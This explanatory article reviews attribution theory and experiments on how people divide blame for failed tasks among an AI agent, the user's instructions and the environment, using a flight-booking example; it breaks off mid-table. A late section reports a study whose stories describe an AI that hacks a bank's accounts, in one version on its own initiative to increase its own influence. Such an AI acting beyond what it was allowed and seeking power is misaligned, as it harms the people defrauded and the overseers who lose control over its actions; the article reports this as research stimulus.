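# Attributing blame for failed AI agent tasks among the agent, the instructions and the environment

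## What it means to blame the agent, the instructions or the environment

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through several actions of its own, such as running commands or using websites. A user delegates a task by giving it to the agent along with the authority to decide how to do it. Psychologists call a person's judgment about what or who caused an outcome an attribution. When a delegated task fails, the three main candidates for the cause are the agent, the instructions and the environment. The instructions are everything the user told the agent, from the request itself to standing rules written months earlier. The environment is what the agent runs on and acts through: websites, outside services, tools, permissions and computing infrastructure. A user who blames the wrong candidate has made a misattribution.

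Suppose a user tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight on Friday", leaves, and returns to the message "booking not completed".

Suppose an agent fails to book a flight, and the user sees a three-word failure message. The message would be the same whether the instructions, the agent or the environment caused the failure. The instructions could have caused it if the user asked on a Thursday for a Friday flight, meaning Friday of next week, and the agent searched for a seat leaving the next day. The agent then found nothing under a price cap that the user had written into its standing rules in the spring and forgotten. The agent could have caused the failure if the request was clear and the airline's site was working, but the agent misread the calendar, saw Saturday's date in the summary and gave up instead of going back a step. The environment could have caused it if the agent did everything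 right until the airline's payment page timed out.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. A request to book for Friday, with no date, is a poor request, and a good agent would have asked which Friday. Either the date or the question would have saved the booking, so attributing the failure to a single fault is a simplification.

### Four questions that run together

A user who says "the agent messed up" could be answering any of four questions: what caused the failure, who is accountable for it, who deserves blame, or what to change next time. The answers differ often enough that it matters which question the user is answering.

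Cause is a question of fact. Roughly, something was a cause if the booking would have gone through without it, and many things pass that test. People shorten the list in predictable ways. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015), a history of the field, takes an example from legal philosophy of a fire in an operating room. Oxygen was necessary for the fire, but people name the lighted cigarette as the cause because oxygen is the normal thing to find there. They also tend to stop searching once they reach a deliberate human act. A user who sees airline sites time out every week may well treat a time-out as normal and look for a more unusual cause, such as a newly installed agent.

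Whoever answers for a failure must explain it, repair it or pay for it, and may not be the one at fault. Alicke and colleagues describe vicarious liability laws, under which a bar owner can face criminal sanctions because a bartender served a minor, even if the owner took every reasonable precaution. The same can happen when a user delegates a task to an agent. Suppose the user had allowed the agent to pay without asking, and it bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday. The agent chose the wrong date, but the fare was lost because of a permission in the environment, which the user had set. If the user's employer asks who will cover the ticket, "the agent picked the date" correctly identifies one fault but doesn't answer the question. If the agent's provider had turned that permission on by default, the provider might also have to answer for the loss.

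Philosophers of technology call this difficulty the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the two investigators who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person. A failed flight booking is trivial by comparison, but it also involves many parties: the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent around it, the airline, the bank and the user.

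To blame someone or something is to hold them at fault, which goes further than calling them a cause or holding them answerable. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, point out that a person can blame lateness on a traffic jam without thinking the jam blameworthy. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, treat a causal role as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Blame in turn requires responsibility, but a responsible person may escape it by having an excuse or justification. In one of their test stories, a general orders a practice strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them, and they are injured when the platoon leader picks it. The general's order is among the causes, but only the platoon leader knew the workers were there. Anyone who delegates gives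 similar orders, setting a goal and leaving the means open.

What to change next time is a practical question, and the best change may have little to do with what caused the failure. If a bank's fraud check blocks payments by software, the bank's system caused the failure, but the user's easiest remedy is to have the agent stop at the payment page. People often look for causes in order to decide what to change. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, quotes the psychologist Harold Kelley's view that the person making attributions seeks "effective management of himself and his environment". How much to trust the agent with the next task depends on the same judgment.

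### How little a bare failure settles

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes outcomes from behaviours. Someone who finds a scratch on a car door has seen only an outcome and learns very little from it, not even whether a person was involved. They would learn much more from the behaviour, such as seeing a person drag a key along the door. A user who returns from lunch to find that an agent's task has failed has likewise seen only the outcome, not the behaviour that led to it.

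Some invented figures show how much this leaves open. They are an illustration and measure nothing. Say the instructions are at fault in 10% of tasks, the agent in 10% and the environment in 5%, that any such fault makes the task fail, and that two faults rarely coincide. Then about 25 tasks in 100 fail, and the chance that the instructions were at fault, given only that the task failed, is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.40.

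The same calculation gives 40% for the agent and 20% for the environment. A user who blames the agent after every failure would be wrong about 60% of the time, even though no other cause is more likely.

If the faults occur independently, the results barely change. About 23 tasks in 100 fail. The instructions alone account for 37% of those failures, the agent alone for 37%, the environment alone for 18%, and a combination of these for the remaining 8%.

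These odds change only with evidence that one candidate would produce more often than the others, so re-examining the result does not help. A screenshot of a frozen payment page would change them, but an apology would not if the agent apologises in the same words whatever went wrong.

### Comparing one failure with others

Attribution theory began as an account of how people judge other people, decades before anyone could delegate tasks to AI agents. Fritz Heider, who started it, argued in 1958 that people take the result of an action to depend on "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Psychologists have since called these internal and external causes. Heider also distinguished what someone does on purpose from what they cause by accident. In an earlier study, he and a colleague showed people a film of geometrical shapes moving in and around a square, and, as Alicke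 and colleagues recount, almost everyone described the shapes as chasing one another or getting angry. People read motives into even very simple movement, and an agent that clicks through a website and writes full sentences gives them much more to interpret.

Heider's scheme has two categories, internal and external, but delegation needs three. What counts as internal also depends on whose perspective is taken. The instructions are external to the agent, like the airline's website, but internal to the user, for whom the agent and the website are both external. A finding that people "made external attributions" for a failed task could therefore mean that they blamed the agent or that they excused it.

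Kelley turned Heider's idea into a method. In his account, people identify a cause by making three comparisons to find what the outcome varies with.

He called one of them consistency. To check it, the user gives the same agent the same flight request several more times. If the agent fails every time, the cause is lasting, and if it fails once in five, the cause is intermittent. This doesn't show whether the agent, the instructions or the environment is to blame, since an agent can have a bad run and a website can be broken for a month.

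Distinctiveness compares the flight with other tasks for the same agent, such as booking a hotel or a train. If the agent manages those, the likely cause is something particular about this flight or this airline. If it fails at everything, the likely cause is the agent, but it could also be the user's standing rules and permissions, which apply to every task. Kelley had no reason to consider this second possibility, but an agent that isn't allowed to use the credit card will fail to book hotels and trains too.

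Consensus compares agents by giving the identical request to a different one. If the second agent also fails, the first seems much less likely to be at fault. Continuing the illustration, suppose the original fault is still present, and the second agent fails 90% of the time when the instructions or the environment are at fault but 20% of the time when only the first agent was. A second failure then cuts the first agent's share from 40% to about 13%, while the instructions rise to 58% and the environment to 29%. If the second agent had succeeded, the first agent's share would have risen to 84%.

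The instructions were initially twice as likely as the environment to be the cause, and they still are after the second failure, because both agents received the same instructions and used the same website. To distinguish the two causes, the user needs a further test, outside Kelley's three, in which the same agent uses the same site but the request names the date and the airport.

People can reason this way when someone gives them the comparisons. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, gave participants 16 short reports of other people's reactions, each with high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and asked what caused each reaction. Alicke and colleagues conclude from this line of research that observers can make the distinctions Kelley described, and that the once common claim that they ignore consensus was exaggerated. But an agent's user has to run the comparisons,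 which takes time and sometimes money, and the fares may have changed by the second attempt, so most people who need a flight will book it themselves instead.

Kelley's model also treats causes as independent and leaves out causal chains, a limit that Alicke and colleagues say he recognised. When a request is vague and the agent doesn't query it, as a better agent would have, the two causes form a chain. Counting successes and failures cannot divide the fault between them.

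### Causes that last and causes within reach

Knowing where a cause lies does not tell the user whether to expect it again. Weiner called a cause's location its locus and added two other properties, stability and controllability. Stability is whether the cause persists. In his example, a rower may succeed in crossing a lake because the lake is narrow, which won't change by tomorrow, or because the wind is favorable, which might. Controllability is whether someone can change the cause at will. Effort and tiredness both lie inside a person and both fluctuate, but people can decide to try harder and mostly cannot decide to be less tired.

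In Weiner's theory, the stability of a cause determines expectations, so a person who attributes a failure to something lasting expects to fail again. Controllability affects emotions such as anger and guilt, as well as what is worth attempting. In the flight example, a cause in the agent, the instructions or the environment could be lasting or temporary, and controllable or not.

| What went wrong | Candidate | Will it recur? | Can the user change it? |
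|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" left the date open | Instructions | Whenever the user words a request that way | Yes, by naming the date |
| A forgotten price cap ruled out every fare | Instructions | Until the user edits the rule | Yes, after remembering that it exists |
| The agent cannot operate this site's calendar | Agent | Until the provider improves the agent | Only by switching agent or site |
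| The agent gave up after a slip it normally corrects | Agent | Now and then | No, but another run may work |
| The payment page timed out | Environment | Occasionally | No, but another run may work |
| The agent had no permission to pay | Environment | On every booking | Yes, in the settings |

A user who correctly blames the environment still does not know whether to wait ten minutes or open the settings. The two rows that call for simply trying again belong to different candidates for blame, so a user can blame the wrong one in those cases and still do the right thing.

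Weiner acknowledged that these labels depend on the perceiver. Ability looks stable until one considers learning, and some people treat luck as a trait. Agents make the problem worse because a provider can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the name on the screen. The evidence for the three properties is fairly good for the settings studied. Weiner lists seven studies that used statistical methods to look for structure in people's causal judgments. Nearly all found locus, and most also found stability and some form of control. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner maintains that these findings are "definitively replicable". But the evidence comes mostly from students explaining exam results, where ability and effort dominate the answers, and effort has no obvious counterpart in software.

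### From cause to blame

Malle and colleagues describe blame as the result of a series of checks. The observer notices that an event violated a norm and asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer considers the person's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. For an unintentional one, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity, which includes being able to foresee it). The theory predicts no blame for an unintentional act unless both are true.

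Applied to the user, this path begins with an unintentional omission of the date. The user probably had some obligation to be precise, since only they knew which Friday they meant, and on a Thursday they could easily have foreseen the confusion. They therefore get a modest amount of blame. If an airline outage caused the failure, the user could not have prevented it and gets no blame. The agent's part in a failure can be intentional or unintentional. If it deliberately passed over a flight because of the price cap, it had a reason, which the user had supplied. If it misread a calendar, its blame depends on whether checking the date was its job and whether it was able to do so.

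Whether software belongs on this path is disputed. Malle and colleagues hold that a target of blame must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Stuart and Kneer report that philosophers broadly agree that blaming a robot makes no sense, but that people in many experiments do it anyway. In studies by Malle's group, some 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for violating a moral norm. In Stuart and Kneer's own experiment, 513 people read about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm, and their ratings of blameworthiness were about equal for all three. So a theory of how users assign blame has to allow for blaming the agent, whether or not philosophers think such blame makes sense. These participants read stories that stated what the robot knew, but the user with the failed booking isn't told what the agent knew.

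That gap matters more for blame than for any of the other three questions, because on this theory blame requires warrant, meaning that the person who blames must be able to give grounds. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same model, communities set standards of evidence for blame because careless blame is harmful, and this pressure makes private judgments more careful too. An agent does not demand grounds, and usually nobody else is watching, so a user can decide that it is useless and never have to defend the verdict. It seems likely that people blame agents more loosely than they blame colleagues, though the theory was developed for blame between people and this was not tested.

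### Self-serving bias

The user who judges the failed booking also wrote the request. Self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame others or circumstances for failure, is among the better documented findings in psychology. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined the results of 266 studies in a meta-analysis to compare how strongly people attributed good and bad events to internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes. Coalson, in an honours thesis, gives their average effect as d = 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the average rating for a good event is higher than about 83% of the ratings for bad ones.

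Self-serving bias shrinks in settings closer to shared work. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* covers 69 studies of athletes and real sporting results. The effect was 0.62 for personal wins and losses. It was 0.28, based on only four estimates, for athletes judging their own share in a team's result, which is closer to a user and an agent working on one task. The review also found some publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

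In the flight example, the bias would lead the user to suspect the agent or the airline rather than the vague request. Observers also often give too little weight to the circumstances in which someone acted, an error psychologists call correspondence bias. This may lead the user to blame the agent rather than the airline, thinking the agent was clumsy when the payment page was broken. Alicke and colleagues caution that this error is far from inevitable, that East Asian participants favour situational explanations more than Americans do, and that most of the research used Western samples. Both tendencies would lead people to blame the agent if they treat software as they treat a teammate or a stranger, and experimenters have tested whether they do by having people share a task with a computer or a robot.

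## Experiments on whether people blame the machine for a shared failure

A common claim is that users take the credit when a task they share with a machine goes well and blame the machine when it goes badly. Jia, Wu and Sundar derived this prediction in *Do We Blame it on the Machine* (2022) from older findings that people show self-serving bias with each other and often apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.

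A test for the bias has to compare failures with successes. Suppose a user gives the agent 70 out of 100 points of responsibility for a failed flight booking and keeps 30. If the same user would also give the agent 70 points for a successful booking, there is no bias. The user thinks the agent did most of the work, which may well be true. The bias would appear if the agent's share rose from, say, 40 points after a success to 70 after a failure, when both parties had done the same things each time. Experimenters usually have to rig the outcomes so that they don't depend on how well either party performed.

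### Blame that means little more than cause

Knowing what users mean when they blame a machine helps in judging whether they blame it unfairly. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian research university. Each 90-minute interview included two invented cases in which someone had delegated a decision to a computer. In one, a radiation treatment system overdosed a cancer patient because of a computer error, much as the Therac-25 had. In the other, a system that rates job seekers rejected a qualified worker.

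Most of the students thought of computers as agents of a sort. Seventy-nine percent said that computers make decisions, 45% said that they have intentions, and 83% said at least one of these. But every student who said that computers make decisions added that those decisions differ from human ones. Far fewer, an average of 21% or about six students, consistently blamed the computer for the error.

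That share did not change significantly with the amount of human involvement. The interviewers described a fully automated system, then one run by someone with little authority, such as a hospital orderly, and then one overseen by an expert, such as the attending physician. But only about six students blamed the computer, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages, because they show that students blamed the computer mostly for helping to cause the harm and people mostly for being at fault. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications were that it had taken part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their justifications were that the person had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence.

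Students also gave different reasons for excusing the computer and excusing a person. When they declined to blame the computer, 97% of their reasons were that a computer lacks the kind of agency that makes blame appropriate. When they declined to blame a person, the most common reason (55%) was that the person had done the job adequately, which almost nobody said of the computer. A user who says "the agent messed up" may mean only that the agent was handling the booking when it failed, and may never have considered whether it did a reasonable job.

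These students had no part in either failure, and the interviewers told them that a computer error had occurred, so the study cannot show a self-serving bias. The study is also dated. Nearly all the students (95%) explained their views on computer decisions by saying that computers follow fixed rules or lack free will, which people may find harder to say of an agent that words its answers differently on every run.

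### People who shared the task

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied whether people who had worked with a computer themselves blamed it for a shared failure. They assigned 80 participants to eight groups of ten, which differed in whether the outcome was good or bad, whether the computer's apparent personality resembled the participant's, and how much control the participant had.

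Similarity weakened the bias after both good and bad outcomes. After a bad outcome, participants with a similar computer were less likely to blame it and more likely to blame themselves than participants with a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they were more likely to credit the computer and less likely to credit themselves. This resembles the smaller bias that athletes show about team results. In both settings people seem fairer to a partner they feel close to, though nobody has shown that the reason is the same.

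These experiments compare two kinds of computer. They show that how users divide blame depends on how they regard the machine, but the same difference could appear even if both groups mostly blamed themselves. They do not measure how large the bias is when an ordinary user works with an ordinary program.

By contrast, participants with more control attributed both good and bad outcomes more to themselves. This looks more like a sensible judgment than a self-serving one, since a person who controls more of a task usually has more to do with how it turns out. Someone protecting their self-image would accept the extra credit but refuse the extra blame. A user who delegates a task gives up most of the control, so this finding suggests that even an unbiased user would feel less responsible for the failed booking and less proud of the successful one.

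Serenko and Cocosila's *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) reports an experiment with current and potential users of Microsoft's interface agents, software helpers in office programs, the best known of which was an animated paperclip. Whether participants credited themselves for successes and blamed the helper for failures depended on the kind of support the helper gave.

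Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats*, reported much the same result from an experiment with 202 Microsoft Office users, again contrary to the usual prediction. The two papers agree so closely that it is safer to count them as one result. Both also link greater autonomy in the helper to more blame for failure or a stronger bias.

If attributions depend on the kind of help, a single figure for how much people blame AI would be of little use for agents, because one agent gives many kinds of help. A user might blame an agent for entering the wrong passport number but not for suggesting a dull hotel, because choosing the hotel still felt like the user's own decision. This example is a guess at how the finding would apply to agents, since office helpers of that period did far less than an agent that makes bookings and payments.

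Jia and colleagues tested their prediction outdoors. They gave 31 college students a phone with an app to help them find three hidden treasures as fast as possible, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. The app communicated with each student during the hunt and suggested the fastest route. Afterwards the experimenters showed each student a ranking fixed in advance, which placed some students first out of 74 players and others 68th.

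The students believed the ranking. On a seven-point scale, the supposed winners rated their performance relative to other players at 6.06 on average, and the supposed losers rated theirs at 2.20. But the ranking had no statistically significant effect on how much the students attributed to the app (p = .15) or to themselves (p = .06, just above the usual threshold of .05).

The result did affect some students' answers, depending on how sociable they had said they were before the hunt. Less sociable students gave themselves more of a role after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also tended to give the app less of a role after losing, whereas the bias predicts they would give it more. They seem to have thought neither they nor the app had much to do with losing. More sociable students gave the app a fairly large role whether they won or lost.

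The questions make it hard to read these answers as blame. Students rated the statement "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and how far they themselves had felt in control of the game. A student who thought the app had sent them down the wrong street by mistake would have disagreed with that statement even if they blamed the app a good deal. Most complaints about a failed booking also concern mistakes, since users rarely think that an agent chose Saturday on purpose.

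The study was also too small to rule the bias out. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of two groups of about 15 would detect an effect of 0.62 standard deviations (the average for athletes' personal results) about four times in ten, and an effect of 0.28 (the average for team results) about one time in eight. The near-significant result for the self corresponds to roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is not small. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against users taking credit, and somewhat better evidence that users who take credit for a win need not blame the machine for a loss.

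An online experiment with service robots had a more conventional result. Researchers varied whether a humanoid robot succeeded, failed, or failed and then recovered, and whether its design made it seem warm or competent. People credited themselves with the successes and blamed others for the failures, so the bias does sometimes extend to machines.

### Observers who credited the machine

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found nearly the opposite of scapegoating among people who read about a machine rather than using one. In their main experiment, 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The stories varied in whether the system was active, whether it warned by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether the car crashed. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the AI were responsible, on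 a scale from −100 to 100.

| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the driver's responsibility when the AI was active | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| Change in the AI's responsibility when it was active | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
| Driver compared with the active AI | Driver 68 points higher | About equal |

Participants assigned an active AI some responsibility for both crashes and avoided crashes, but rated it 86 points more responsible when the crash was avoided. The driver's rating hardly differed between the two outcomes. Longin and colleagues found the same general pattern of shared responsibility when they asked about blame, praise and causal influence.

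Longin and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Other research on advice between people has found that an adviser seems more in control, and so more responsible, when the result is good. They also connect their result to Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blamed an AI less when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral. Perhaps people set a stricter standard for who counts as a responsible agent once somebody has been hurt.

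This asymmetry may not be a bias, though. A warning that comes before a driver avoids a crash has plausibly helped. If a driver crashes despite an active warning system, a reader can reasonably conclude that the driver failed to respond. But when an agent enters the dates and makes the payment itself, no person acts between its work and the result. There is little reason, then, to expect people to be as generous to an agent after a failed booking as these readers were to the warning system.

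In a follow-up experiment, 194 participants read about crashes in cars whose warning device had no AI. This time, participants did not rate an active device as more responsible than an inactive one. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a machine only if it involves AI. The evidence supports this conclusion better for the machine than for the driver. The driver's rating was still 17 points lower with an active device, compared with 28 points lower with an active AI. The 17-point difference was not statistically reliable in the main model, but the confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero, so people may also hold a driver slightly less responsible when an ordinary device is active.

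Participants in both experiments also regarded the machine as a tool, including those who gave the AI a share of responsibility. So what users say an agent is does not reliably predict how they will judge its failures. Voice and vibration warnings produced nearly the same ratings, which is evidence against the idea that speaking in sentences is enough to attract blame, at least for a device that says only a few words.

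### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in different positions, and much of the disagreement between them comes from that.

| Study | Who judged | What the machine did | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Millett | Students hearing about a case | Made a decision | About a fifth consistently blamed it |
| Moon and Nass | People who had used it | Worked with the user | Less blame if its personality was similar |
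| Serenko | Office software users | Helped within a program | Users did not always blame it |
| Jia and colleagues | People who had used it | Suggested a route | No reliable increase in its role |
| Longin and colleagues | Readers of a story | Warned a driver | Less responsible than the driver |

Observers have no reputation to protect when they judge someone else's failure, so their errors can't be self-serving in the usual sense. The students' interviews and the driving stories are therefore not direct evidence of whether users excuse themselves. They can show how people judge a machine when pride isn't involved. Users' judgments of their own failures would start from that baseline and shift by some amount in their own favour.

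Observers also disagree with one another, probably in part because the machine's role varies. Jia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same hypothetical accident. In Longin and colleagues' stories, an AI advised a human driver, and participants assigned the human more of the responsibility for a crash. An agent that carries out a task is more like the AI driver, while one that only recommends a flight for the user to book is closer to the AI that advised the driver. The same product can do both within an hour, and a user who blames it fairly in one case may not in the other.

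The bias is supposed to protect self-esteem. Jia and colleagues suggest that their losing students had little reason to shift blame, since losing a treasure hunt has almost no consequences. They also cite an earlier argument that the bias is strongest when other people are watching, or when the person chose freely to act or cares a great deal about the result. A user who delegates a task to an agent chose to do so, but often nobody else sees the failure, and few people take much pride in how they word a request for a flight. An employee who must explain to a manager why the whole team has no tickets has more reason to blame the agent.

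The response format can also distort whom participants appear to blame. Suppose a user would assign 70% of the blame to an airline's broken payment page, 20% to the agent and 10% to themselves. If they can divide the blame only between themselves and the agent, the same proportions give the agent 67% and the user 33%. The agent then appears to be mainly at fault, although the user mostly blamed the payment page. Any scale limited to the user and the agent has this problem when the environment caused the failure.

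The answer format can affect how people assign blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a news summary of research by the psychologist Joo, describes experiments in which participants blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a human-like mind. In some of them, Joo created this impression by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. When participants had to divide blame between the parties, they also blamed the company involved less. When they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. The company seemed to escape blame only because, when blame had to be divided, assigning more to the AI left less for the other parties.

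That result bears directly on the common view of the machine as a scapegoat, which takes blame away from someone else. If a user can blame the agent heavily and still blame themselves just as much for the vague request, then strong blame for the agent is not evidence that the user is avoiding responsibility. Only separate ratings of the agent and the user, compared across successes and failures, can show whether the user is shifting blame or blaming both.

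Most of these experiments left out another possible target of blame, the company behind the machine. *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery* reports two experiments that included it, with customers served by a human, a human-like robot or a robot that did not look human. Customers held the firm more responsible for a failure when the one serving them was less human-like, and they forgave less when they blamed the firm. People might therefore blame an agent without a face or a name less, and its provider more. A questionnaire that mentions only the user and the agent would miss blame meant for the provider or record it as blame for the agent.

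### How close the experiments come to delegation

On this evidence, people show a self-serving bias toward machines only under some conditions. Researchers found it with service robots, and Moon and Nass weakened it by changing how similar the computer seemed to its user. Serenko did not find it to be general among office users, and Jia and colleagues found only part of it among some of their students. There is no good basis for assuming that a user who blames an agent is making excuses, or for applying to software the large average effect found in research on people. If the user had little control and the agent did nearly everything, blaming the agent first may be a reasonable guess.

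The treasure hunt most resembles a delegated task in how little participants knew about the cause of their result. A student who learned that they had come 68th could not tell whether the app had chosen a bad route, they had walked too slowly or the other players were unusually fast. A user who returns to "booking not completed" also cannot tell what caused the failure. But the students had followed the app for the whole route and seen its instructions, while a user who was away has not seen the agent choose a date or wait for a payment page.

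The treasure hunt also shows a limit of rigged outcomes. The experimenters assigned each student's ranking, and neither of the two statements let a student say so. Rigging lets researchers detect a bias, because winners and losers have done equally well on average. Researchers can't use it to measure how often people identify the true cause, because neither the student nor the app caused the ranking. A user without self-serving bias could still blame the wrong candidate most of the time.

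Office helpers are closer to agents in another way, since people use them for their own work and some act without being asked. Friedman and Millett's fully automated system involved the most complete delegation, but the students knew from the start that the computer had made an error. Readers of a story often have information that a user lacks. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, participants read about a person who set a harmless goal and an AI that pursued it by illegal means. They blamed the AI more than the person, but they knew which of the two had chosen the means.

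Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation*, also worry that too little of this research involves actual users. They built a simulated self-driving car to let people judge automation after using it themselves and to examine which factors change the bias. But a driver in a simulator still watches the road and can often see what the car did before it went wrong.

An experiment on delegation would need to remove that view. Participants would write their own request, leave the agent to work and return to a short report of the result. The experimenters would decide in advance whether the agent misread the date, the request was ambiguous or the payment page failed, and would include successful bookings for comparison. Participants would then rate themselves, the agent, the website and the provider separately, and could answer "I can't tell". Comparing the ratings after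 successes and failures would measure the bias, and comparing them with the fault the experimenters chose would measure misattribution. For many failed bookings, "I can't tell" would be the most accurate answer, but the two-party scales in these experiments did not include it.

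## Experiments on blame when the agent, not the user, chose the means

Unlike a car's warning system or a route-finding app, which leave the decisions to a person, an agent makes many decisions itself. A user who writes "book a flight for Friday" leaves it to choose the airline, the website and the seat, and one who writes "get me to Lisbon this weekend" also leaves it to choose between a plane and a train. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it, rather than the user, chooses the goal and the means. In most experiments, people blame a machine more when it has more autonomy. But the most detailed evidence comes from stories about an AI that chose to commit a crime, which is very different from a failed booking.

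### Robots and software with more or less autonomy

Experimenters first studied this with robots. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) examined how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect the way people assign blame and credit. A later study, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, summarises the result as people giving more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

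Credit rose as well as blame, so this wasn't scapegoating, but it could still lead to misattribution. Suppose an agent chooses an airline by itself and the booking fails because the bank's computers are down. The agent's choice didn't matter, since a booking with any airline would have failed. If the robot result carries over, the user would still blame this agent more than one that had used an airline the user named.

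NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a study in which Furlough, Stokes and Gillan also let people blame the environment. The 164 participants read stories about tasks that a human and a robot had failed at together. Some stories emphasised the human's part in the failure, some the robot's and some the environment's. Participants then divided the blame among the three.

In general, participants blamed the human most, then the robot, then the environment. They blamed a robot without autonomy almost as little as the environment, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. Gillan's university announced that people usually blame the robot if it is autonomous, but the study's abstract supports only the claim that they blame it almost as much as the human. The ranking covers stories with different causes, so it doesn't show that people overlooked the environment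 when it was at fault. It does suggest that people treat a machine more like a colleague, and less like part of the surroundings, when it has autonomy.

In *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach asked 266 people how responsible they and the software were for a birthday card they had designed online. The more autonomy people thought the software had, the more responsibility they gave it (a correlation of 0.39) and the less they gave themselves (−0.35). On a five-point scale, they rated the software's responsibility at 3.70 on average and their own at 3.18.

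Half of the participants had a cartoon guide called Tom, who spoke in the first person, and the other half had plain written instructions. The guide made no detectable difference to how much responsibility people gave the software. Everyone otherwise used the same program, so they differed mostly in how autonomous they thought it was. The correlation doesn't show whether that impression came first. Someone who disliked their card might have decided afterwards that the software had made all the choices. Making a birthday card is also not a failed task, so these figures concern responsibility in general rather than blame.

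### Three stories about one hacked bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested the effect of an AI agent's autonomy. Participants from the UK and the US read that a powerful AI, after a user called Henry Brown talked to it, had hacked hundreds of accounts at an invented bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. Brown and the AI were rated on separate scales from 0 to 100, so participants could blame both heavily or neither.

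In a first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they gave the AI 78.4 points of blame and Brown 45.0. They mentioned intention or foresight in 26% of their explanations, autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%.

In a second study, about 160 participants each read one of three versions of the story. In one, Brown told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he again asked only for quick money. In the third, he made no request but told the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI decided to gather money to increase its own influence.

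| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user set the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user set only the goal | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI set the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user 37 points less and the AI 26 points more when the AI, rather than the user, chose the means. The AI's position in the chain of events cannot explain this, because the AI carried out the hacking in every version. If people blamed whoever acted last, they would have blamed the AI most each time.

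Participants also distinguished cause from blame. When the AI followed Brown's order to hack the bank, they rated it 62.2 as a cause but only 47.4 for blame. They seem to have regarded the order as a partial excuse. When the AI itself had chosen to hack the bank, the two ratings were much closer, at 79.5 and 73.7.

But the two versions of Brown differed in intent as well as in how much freedom they gave the AI. Carro and Lagnado described the Brown who ordered the hacking as "a malicious user", while the Brown who asked for money made an innocent request. The second Brown probably got less blame partly because he meant no harm, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the AI's autonomy. A user who dictates every step of a flight booking means no harm either, and would presumably get far less than 87 points of blame if the booking failed.

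Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no measurable difference to how much blame it received. If blame simply rose with autonomy, the AI's rating should have risen, and at 73 it could have gone higher. Blame seems to depend more on who chose the harmful act than on how much freedom the AI had overall.

Participants also blamed Brown as much when he had asked for nothing as when he had made a vague request, so the average of 50 points he received for "generate money quickly" is poor evidence that people were punishing him for being vague. To test this, researchers would need to compare his request with a more careful one that still left the means open, such as "generate money quickly, but stay within the law". The standard deviation of the user's blame was 31 points, so many participants blamed him heavily and many hardly at all.

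### The same acts by a person

Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles to see whether people judge an AI differently from a person who does the same thing. In the swapped version, the AI gave Brown the instruction, and Brown hacked the bank. This table compares the result with the original stories.

| What the instruction set | Who instructed whom | Blame for the one who instructed | Blame for the one who hacked |
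|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | Human instructed AI | 87 | 47 |
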